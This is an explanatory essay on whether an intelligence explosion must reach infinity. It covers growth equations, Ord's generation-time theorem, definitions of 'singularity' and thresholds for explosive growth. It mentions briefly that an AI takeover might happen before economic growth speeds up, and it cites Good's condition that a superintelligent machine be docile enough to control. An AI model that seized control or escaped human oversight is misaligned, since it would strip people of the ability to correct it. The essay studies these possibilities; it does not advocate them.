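# Can an intelligence explosion have limits? Fast bounded growth and the idea of unlimited progress

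## What do people mean by an intelligence explosion, and by a singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the capability of machines, caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems helping to design better AI systems, which then help to design even better ones. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, often under the name "technological singularity" or "the singularity". For most of that time they were speculating about machines that nobody knew how to build. The subject is now a practical one for AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it hands a growing share of its AI development to AI systems.

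People who use these terms disagree partly about what the terms mean and partly about how growth would continue once it had begun. Some mean growth with no upper limit, or growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. Others mean growth that is very fast by historical standards and later levels off.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human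 intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument needs another step to get from a better machine to an explosion, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supplies it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord points out that the design step has to repeat, so that one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work in general, including building successors. With that step, the argument describes a runaway sequence of machines, but it doesn't establish how fast they improve, what curve the improvement follows or where it ends.

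Good's argument does not specify how much each machine improves on the last, or how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the original machine's capability, the next adds a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that built it, yet none is ever twice as capable as the original. Now suppose that every machine is twice as capable as its maker. This sequence has no ceiling, but whether anyone would call it an explosion depends on whether a generation takes a week or thirty years. Both cases fit Good's premises. He thought that doubling the cost might turn a human-level machine into an ultraintelligent one, and that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but these estimates do not cover the size or speed of later improvements. The explosion metaphor does not settle whether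 growth has a limit either, since real explosions stop when the fuel runs out.

"Unquestionably" was too strong in any case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find as research goes on, or if the process has to wait for something that better AI cannot supply.

### Some vocabulary of growth

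A feedback loop exists when the output of a process returns to it as an input. Savings grow this way, because the interest earns interest. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops in AI. In the quickest, AI improves the algorithms and training methods behind AI, and the improved systems then do better research on algorithms. In another, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more of them. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. Most technologies arguably have such a loop, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but most have not exploded.

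A growth rate is an increase expressed as a percentage of the starting amount. A town that goes from 100,000 people to 107,000 in a year has grown by 7 per cent. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, which at 7 per cent a year is about ten years.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so its percentage growth rate falls. Ten new houses a year is 10 per cent growth in a village of 100 houses but only 5 per cent once the village has 200. Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant, and therefore the doubling time too. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil illustrates this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) with an old story in which the inventor of chess asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board holds about four billion grains, roughly the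 yield of one large field, and the whole board holds about 18 million trillion.

S-shaped growth looks nearly exponential at first, is steepest in the middle and then flattens towards a ceiling. Mathematicians call its simplest form logistic growth. Another of Kurzweil's stories illustrates it, though he uses the story to make a point about exponentials. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, a lake owner watches for lily pads that double in number every few days, and for months sees only tiny patches. Once the pads cover 1 per cent of the water, they are fewer than seven doublings from covering all of it, and then they have no room left to spread. Crowding hardly affects the early doublings but slows the last ones.

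### The senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a longer history than Good's phrase. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the term in a magazine article in 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made it widely known and describes the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

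Vinge's claim is mainly about the limits of human foresight. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, they will create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale, and people will be unable to predict the results. He wrote of an "exponential runaway" and credited Good with capturing its essence. He gave no equation for it, and his argument does not need one, because a process that levels off far above the human range would be just as hard to predict. Vinge also took seriously the possibility that no runaway would occur. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design, computer performance would level off, and the result would be a golden age and an end of progress. He said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

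Kurzweil uses "singularity" for something closer to a historical trend. In his account, the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He sees machine intelligence as a late stage in an acceleration that goes back to the first living cells. His singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. It would look like a break in history to anyone living through it, but he says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical break. His theory also includes limits. Growth from any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It is exponential until the method's potential is exhausted, and then another method takes over and continues the long-run exponential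 trend.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) was frustrated that people conflated these ideas, so he separated three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's limit of prediction) and the intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing to 2099 makes a prediction that the event-horizon school considers impossible, and also assumes that smarter-than-human researchers would not change the trend.

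Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school. In its strong form, the school holds that self-improvement is like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each gain in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further gain of similar size. On this view, growth need not be smoothly exponential, and it produces minds many orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones "before it hits physical limits". The thesis therefore includes a ceiling, even as stated by one of its best-known advocates. In a later paper on what he calls the microeconomics of the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky took up the matter Good had passed over, treating it as a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its intelligence in improving itself.

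In mathematics, "singularity" has a much narrower meaning. A growth curve has a singularity at some date if it passes every finite level before that date. On a graph, the curve gets steeper as it approaches a vertical line that it never crosses. Exponential growth also has no upper limit, but it is finite on every date, so it has no singularity. Growth does have a singularity if, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. "Unlimited" growth can therefore mean either growth that never stops or growth that reaches infinity by a particular date.

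In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use.

| Meaning | What it asserts | Proponents whom Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Gary Flake |
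| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
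| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and begins to slow | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | "Few, if any" |

The last two rows are the extremes, with the singularity as the midpoint of a bounded process in one and as infinity in the other. Sandberg described how the bounded version might work. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge rises along a logistic curve towards everything knowable. The singularity would then be the historically very brief transition from almost no technology to nearly all possible technology. It may already have happened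 in some fields. D. J. LePoire fitted the history of physics to a logistic curve and found its midpoint in 1925.

Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion-point meaning as a definition without an argument, and asked why that moment should matter more than any other. This is a fair criticism of the definition alone, but Sandberg's version has premises. It also has the significant implication that a civilisation could go through most of its technological development in a very short time and then find little left to discover.

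### Who expects progress without limit?

Sandberg knew of one possible believer in infinite progress, the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler's Omega Point theory holds that a collapsing universe would reach a state of infinite information at its final moment, though the minds inside would experience endless time before then. The theory is about the fate of the cosmos and has little to do with AI research.

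Kurzweil has repeatedly rejected the idea of infinite progress, though many readers think he predicts it. Sandberg reproduces part of an exchange between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec about the mathematics of the singularity. Moravec had proposed equations that reach infinity at a definite date, and Kurzweil replied that he found such equations hard to justify theoretically. He thought the data might support "double" exponential growth, in which the exponential rate itself grows exponentially, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), an appendix to his 2005 book contains formulas he derived that could run to infinity, but he set them aside, citing "apparently finite resources of matter and energy". According to the same post, Yudkowsky expressed similar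 disbelief when someone asked him about infinite progress after a talk.

In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, memory or anything else measurable, and estimated that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second. He added that if a future civilisation learned to create and colonise other universes, its intelligence could in time exceed any finite level, but he called this speculative. This is a claim about growth that never stops, and it sets no deadline.

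The philosopher Chalmers (2016) argued in *The Singularity* that speed and intelligence might go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time, perhaps as far as physics permits. He conceded that this might not be a singularity in the strict sense, but thought it was similar enough to keep the name.

Hardly anyone believes in the infinity, but many models contain one because it arises easily. In a model from 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff let machines join the community of computer scientists. A larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, and cheaper computing lets the same money buy more machines. Sandberg worked through a case in which computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years. Depending on how much money goes into AI, the curve reaches infinity in under five years, in about eleven, or in a little over twenty-one. The slowest case has a hundredth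 of the spending of the fastest, so even a cut that large only delays the infinity.

The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen considered infinite knowledge in finite time impossible, so they judged any model that allows it implausible. Kurzweil chose his double exponential for much the same reason. Sandberg thought this reasoning too hasty. Newton's theory of gravity also yields infinities in extreme cases, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A growth model can likewise describe several decades accurately even if it fails near the point where it predicts infinity.

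Ord comes to the same view in 2026. He is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that an AI's capability will literally become infinite. People who build singular models typically expect the equation to stop holding before the critical date. An exponential often describes the early part of an S-curve well, and Ord sees no reason why a singular curve could not do the same. It might fit for only a short time, but if the ceiling were many orders of magnitude above the starting point, capability could grow enormously in that time. This seems the better response to the infinity, which is poor evidence that progress will be unlimited but doesn't justify dismissing what the model implies about the years before it.

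Critics have often made the second mistake. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume the idea must involve a mathematical infinity, and so could be ignored as physically impossible.

### Definitions still in conflict

The strictest recent definition comes from Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, who wrote in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". Almost nobody in the field expects an intelligence explosion in that sense. Most of the economists' analysis is about what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up through its own feedback while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. Such an acceleration can be temporary, but they think even a temporary one would be notable.

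Ord, writing a month earlier, used "intelligence explosion" for rapidly escalating AI capabilities and included kinds of growth that never become singular. Davidson and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for any case where a feedback loop in which AI improves AI makes progress very fast. They don't specify how fast, and they ask how far the explosion could run before it met physical limits. They also don't require progress to keep accelerating. If AI replaced human researchers and progress became much faster, then held its new pace, they would still count it. The broad usage is not new. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, defined the explosion by its outcome and declined to assume that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or that AI progress would accelerate at all.

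The difference matters when describing a particular future. Suppose a company automates its AI research, its software becomes a thousand times more efficient within a year, and progress then flattens out. Davidson and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, although part of that year might qualify as a self-sustaining acceleration.

"Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the process behind an explosion, is used even less consistently. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to early signs, which Anthropic said it was seeing, that AI was helping to speed up AI research. In June Anthropic defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". The process had therefore begun in Axios' sense but not in Anthropic's. A note from METR,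 an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, describes a third usage in between, which requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The two people who wrote the note, both of whom also worked on the economists' paper, decided to avoid the term in technical work. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had already traced the terminology from Good onwards in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shows that writers coined most of the terms once and never used them again. "Intelligence explosion" and "singularity" are among the few that caught on, but neither has an agreed meaning.

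From here on, "intelligence explosion" broadly means a rapid rise in machine capability caused by AI systems helping to build better ones, whatever the shape of the curve and whether or not it levels off. "Rapid" means at least ten times faster than the previous trend, a threshold that needs its own defence. "Recursive self-improvement" means any contribution by AI to making better AI, at any speed and with or without human involvement. "Singular growth" means growth that passes every finite level before a definite date. "Self-sustaining acceleration" keeps the meaning Cunningham and colleagues gave it. Their stricter use of "intelligence explosion" is precise, but it would settle by definition whether an explosion can have limits.

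## What would it take for growth to run to infinity?

Growth reaches infinity on a definite date if it speeds up strongly enough. Economists and AI researchers usually model this acceleration with the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the capability or efficiency of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. The growth exponent p determines how much faster progress becomes as AI improves, because doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. The real value of p depends on how much research gains from better AI and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

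### One equation, many curves

When p is 0, A rises at the same speed however capable the systems become, so growth is linear. When p is 1/2, doubling A makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and A eventually grows as the square of time. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. For any p above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

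Suppose, for example, that dA/dt = 0.1A², with time in years and A equal to 1 at the start, so A at first grows at 10 per cent a year. Dividing by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = 0.1t, which rearranges to A = 10/(10 − t). A reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It passes 100 about five weeks before the end of year 10 and 1,000 less than four days before the end. At t = 10 the formula divides by zero, and from then on it has no meaning.

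The table compares this curve with others that also start at A = 1 and grow at first by 10 per cent a year.

| Exponent p | Type of growth | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 90 | 9,990 | Never |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 43.2 | 612 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 23.0 | 69.1 | Never |
| 1.01 | Singular | 22.8 | 66.7 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | Singular | 20.6 | 49.9 | 100 |
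| 2 | Singular | 9 | 9.99 | 10 |

Moravec was surprised that changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity, so he looked for the point where it first appears. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above 1 is enough. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later, but it disappears only at exactly 1.

Knowing only that a growth equation reaches infinity tells us very little about the next few decades, because the date can be so remote that it hardly matters. With an exponent of 1.01, A reaches infinity in a thousand years, and it takes 67 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 69 years for an ordinary exponential.

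### A general test

The speed of AI progress need not be a power of A, so Ord replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) and asks which functions take A to infinity in finite time. His test adds up the time each small gain takes. If A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before that much time has gone by. f(A) must also stay above zero, or growth could stall on the way.

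For f(A) = 0.1A², with A starting at 1, the integral is 10, which is the ten years found above. For f(A) = 0.1A, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so an endless series of doublings takes forever. In general, growth is super-exponential if the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but it is singular only if the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

In the power-law family these conditions always occur together, since every exponent above 1 satisfies both. The equation dA/dt = A log A satisfies only one of them. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, which rises without limit but very slowly. If we slow the equation by a factor of ten to make it comparable with the table, and start from A = 2, the first doubling takes 6.9 years, the next 4.1 and the one after that 2.9. The tenth takes just under a year and the hundredth about five weeks. These times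 shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows slowly but eventually exceeds any number, so A is finite on every date. The resulting curve is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred to anything faster.

This growth is also very steep. By year 69, A has doubled a thousand times, which multiplies it by a number with 302 digits, while steady exponential growth of 10 per cent a year would have doubled it only ten times. Any physical ceiling would have stopped the faster growth long before then. Growth without a singularity could therefore still be unmanageable.

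Ord arrived at this equation independently and later found that Kurzweil had already justified it with the same argument. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Total progress is then proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm.

Equations of this type leave little room between exponential and singular growth. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor in A log A makes the curve singular again. Multiplying A log A by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, which still doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Further logarithms can be added in the same way, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the curve singular. Ord concedes that a small change in how hard ideas are to find could push a real process out of this narrow range.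 He thinks the range would be little more than an interesting footnote if AI improved continuously.

### Why the length of a generation matters

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce further improvement. In the example with A², A goes from 1,000 to 2,000 in under two days, and the next doubling takes less than a day. But humans or machines have to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

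He compares it with the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The speaker gets louder each time the microphone picks up its sound, but the sound first has to cross the room. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short are often inaudible, so a continuous equation describes them well enough, but in AI a step could last months or years.

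Suppose the process in the example runs in yearly generations, each adding 0.1A² to the A it starts from. After ten years, when the continuous curve is infinite, A is only about 6. It then reaches about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16, but it is finite on every date. This would be true however large the improvements were, because only a finite number of generations fit in before a given date and each adds a finite amount. The generations don't have to be equally long. If there is any minimum generation time, whether a year or a second, singular growth is impossible.

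A doubling time that shrinks towards zero does not by itself mean that growth is approaching an infinity. During year 16 of the example, A doubles more than ten times, or about once every five weeks, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero in later years, but the process still completes one generation a year. The doubling time depends on both the length of a generation and the size of the improvement, so enormous improvements can shorten it while the generation time stays the same.

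Ord's result also holds if AI improves smoothly rather than in separate steps, as it might when a company uses new tools or half-finished models without waiting for the next release. A smooth process with a fixed delay has no singularity either. Suppose that the speed of progress today depends on the capability of AI six months ago. During the first six months, the speed depends only on levels that AI has already reached, all of them finite, so capability is still finite at the end. The same reasoning applies to every six months after that.

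Singular growth becomes possible again if generations keep getting shorter. Under what Ord calls the Singularity Theorem, when capability rises in generations, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations end before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A never rises above a fixed level, however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many generations end within a finite period, and A passes every finite level in that period. Ord names the requirement that the times have a finite total after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race.

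Meeting one requirement can't make up for failing the other, and Ord uses two feedback loops to show how strange the results can be. In one, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth generation ends after 25 months and takes A to a number with 620 digits. This loop still never produces a singularity, because its generation times add up to infinity.

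In the other loop, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, a only slightly faster decline, and adds 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the improvements add up to infinity, so this loop does have a singularity. Yet by the end of year 100, about seven months before the singularity, A has gained only about 516 units. A process with a singularity can therefore grow much more slowly than one without for almost its whole history.

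Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that if AI improvement accelerates, super-exponential growth without a singularity should be the default expectation. He also thinks the power-law models that economists have applied to AI make singular growth look easier than it is. His argument against infinite growth is persuasive because it assumes only that every useful improvement takes some minimum time to make and put to work. It is a much weaker reason to expect modest growth, as the 26 million in year 16 shows. A minimum generation time changes the later course of an explosion, but a great deal can happen before generation times get that short.

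### Faster computers, shorter generations

In the classic case of shrinking generations, machines speed up their own designers. Ord simplifies a 1985 argument by Solomonoff. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The digital researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, which adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings have taken place by then.

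This satisfies both the theorem's requirements, but the schedule soon becomes implausible. The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, and each would have to include designing new chips, manufacturing them and moving the researchers onto them. Ord points out that improving chips has also required growing amounts of labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly a new generation of hardware can be produced.

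The original argument, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), uses two equations rather than a series of halving intervals. They describe a loop in which cheaper computing enlarges the research community and a larger community makes computing cheaper. If c is the size of the community, x the computing power per dollar and R the rate of spending, then dc/dt = Rx, and the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. When AI has made the community twice its original size, x doubles every two years instead of every four.

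Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, where a is a constant that makes the initial doubling time four years. For large c this is the p = 2 case again. The square comes from the loop, not from an assumption Solomonoff made at the outset, and it means that any positive rate of spending eventually sends c to infinity.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) examined how much of this optimism is needed for growth to run to infinity. He started by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of unaided humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. The singularity remains when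 humans also contribute at a steady pace.

Moravec soon decided that the assumption was too generous. Independent inventions may multiply one another's effects, as when a better sorting method runs on a better circuit, but much new knowledge only replaces old knowledge or dilutes its value. So he weakened the link between knowledge and computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as the square of knowledge, and the model again produces a singularity, which Moravec had not expected.

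Ord, describing Moravec's work, puts the same question in terms of generations. Suppose that a generation's length is inversely proportional to the speed of its machines. If successive generations run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original speed, and so on, their lengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum of these lengths grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the speeds are instead 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original, the lengths have a finite total. With a first generation of two years, infinitely many generations would end within about three years and four months. Computer speed therefore has to rise only a little faster than linearly from one generation to the next, and doesn't have to double each time.

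Moravec's refinement makes the speed requirement look easy to meet, but it doesn't address the parts of the loop that faster computers cannot shorten. If a chip factory needs two months to process a batch of chips, however fast its designers think, then every generation that depends on new chips takes at least two months.

### Where the equations stop applying

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would reach the infinity his equations predicted, which he took as a sign of "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The weak point in his argument was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That trend had so far depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new methods coming to sustain it for several more orders of magnitude, but said that expecting it to continue beyond that was only faith based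 on past performance.

Solomonoff instead used the model for a finite forecast. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the equations reached infinity in about eleven years. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" but thought it very likely that the scientific community would become at least 100 times as large in that time. He listed the main advances of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. Whether his forecast was reasonable depends on how well the equations work up to a hundredfold increase, not on what they do at infinity.

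An equation of this kind has long been tested against human population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They argued that people, unlike most animals, cooperate better as their numbers rise, so a larger population can grow at a higher percentage rate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that they used 24 estimates of world population covering the past 2,000 years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, describes their model as a power law, and the exponent that fitted best was about 2.

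Later work supported the fit to the past. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which also implies an exponent of about 2. The forecast also did well for a while. Willms notes that the population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the article and the predicted date, though SciTechDaily puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. On the predicted date there were about 8.3 billion people, according to a figure DeGeurin (2026) gave a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. By then, demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about low birth rates.

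The law had stopped working much earlier. According to the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, cited in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, population growth reached its highest rate ever in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's article appeared. The total population therefore kept up with the forecast for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating. Growth slowed because families had fewer children, not because people had run out of food or space. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

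An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date described population growth over a long period, but it couldn't be used to predict how long before that date it would fail, or why. The acceleration ended more than sixty years early, with about three billion people alive, because of a change in behaviour that the equation left out. An acceleration in AI could likewise end far below any physical ceiling, or it could continue through many orders of magnitude, and the exponent alone isn't enough to tell which will happen.

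### Why measurements cannot settle it

Ord shows that engineers cannot tell whether AI progress is heading for a singularity by measuring it, however carefully, unless they already know which family of curves it follows. His test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Under every one of these equations, AI climbs through any finite range in a finite time, so whether there is a singularity always depends on how f(A) behaves at higher levels.

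Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. Anyone who assumed a power law would infer an exponent above 1, and therefore growth to infinity in finite time. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite on every date. Slow growth doesn't rule out an infinity either. A process could follow the p = 1/2 curve until A reached 1,000 and the p = 2 curve from then on. It would reach infinity in finite time, although every measurement below 1,000 would show growth slower than exponential.

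Knowing the family would be of limited help, because measurements of AI capability are noisy and a small difference in the exponent can determine whether growth reaches infinity. After twenty years, A has grown 7.39-fold on the exponential from the table and 7.54-fold on the curve with an exponent of 1.01, a difference of 2 per cent. Only the second curve reaches infinity, but no existing measure of intelligence is precise enough to tell the two apart.

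Ord still thinks measurement has some use. If a 1 per cent rise in A speeds up progress by more than 1 per cent over some range, he counts that as limited evidence for an explosion, and a smaller effect as limited evidence against one. He would also want to know whether the effect was getting stronger or weaker, and above all how quickly and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run that produces a new model and for the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows it.

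## Can linear or S-shaped growth be fast enough to count as explosive?

A minimum generation time keeps growth finite, but finite growth can still be extremely fast, because the shape of a growth curve doesn't determine its speed. In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten illustrated this on the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, with a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The money grows exponentially, but it takes 70 years to double, and Felten did not expect a "wealth explosion" to make him unimaginably rich. Conversely, linear or S-shaped growth can multiply a quantity many times over within a few years if the curve is steep enough.

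### How fast is explosive?

Most of the thresholds in use come from economics. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) calls growth explosive if it reaches 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy every two or three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output must exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes an economy that is only recovering from a disaster. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) still uses the 30 per cent figure when describing the disagreement among economists. Some thought growth above that rate plausible, while Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years.

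Another way to judge a growth rate is to convert it into years of ordinary progress. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy worked out that ten years of growth at 20 per cent would equal about 90 years of progress at 2 per cent, the rate typical of the twentieth century. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent if AI automated the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

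The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether AI's "takeoff", its passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, is slow. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo checked this test against economic history in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The test measures how much warning there is before growth becomes extreme. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent, so a takeoff that Christiano calls slow can far exceed Davidson's threshold.

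Economic output may be a poor guide to what AI is doing. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover might happen before economic growth speeds up at all. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests that steadily improving AI might have little effect on total output until it was close to transforming the economy. Suppose that AI produces a thousandth of the world's output and that this part quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. After about four and a half years, the whole economy begins to double within a year, having grown by only 67 per cent in the previous four. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, although the growth rate of AI's output never changed.

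Thirty per cent a year is also the wrong threshold for a single technology. Felten estimated that computing power grew by 60 per cent a year for several decades, improving about ten-billion-fold in total. That rate is twice Davidson's threshold, but Felten judged that this growth had not fundamentally changed human existence, because turning computing power into things people value seems to have sharply diminishing returns.

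Growth in an economy or a technology can be counted as explosive when one year brings at least as much progress as ten years did under the previous trend. For a world economy that has been growing by 3 per cent a year, the threshold is about 34 per cent a year, which is close to Davidson's figure. For computing power that has been growing by 60 per cent a year, it is a 110-fold improvement every year. Ord uses the same comparison for AI research. If AI sped up the research tenfold, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress, and he thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if the growth curve kept its old shape.

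The threshold of ten is partly a convention, but Erdil and Besiroglu attribute a roughly tenfold acceleration to the Industrial Revolution, and few people would call that ordinary growth. A tenfold acceleration also matters in practice because it fits ten years of change into one. A government can notice a problem, argue about it, pass a law and correct the law's mistakes in ten years, but rarely in one.

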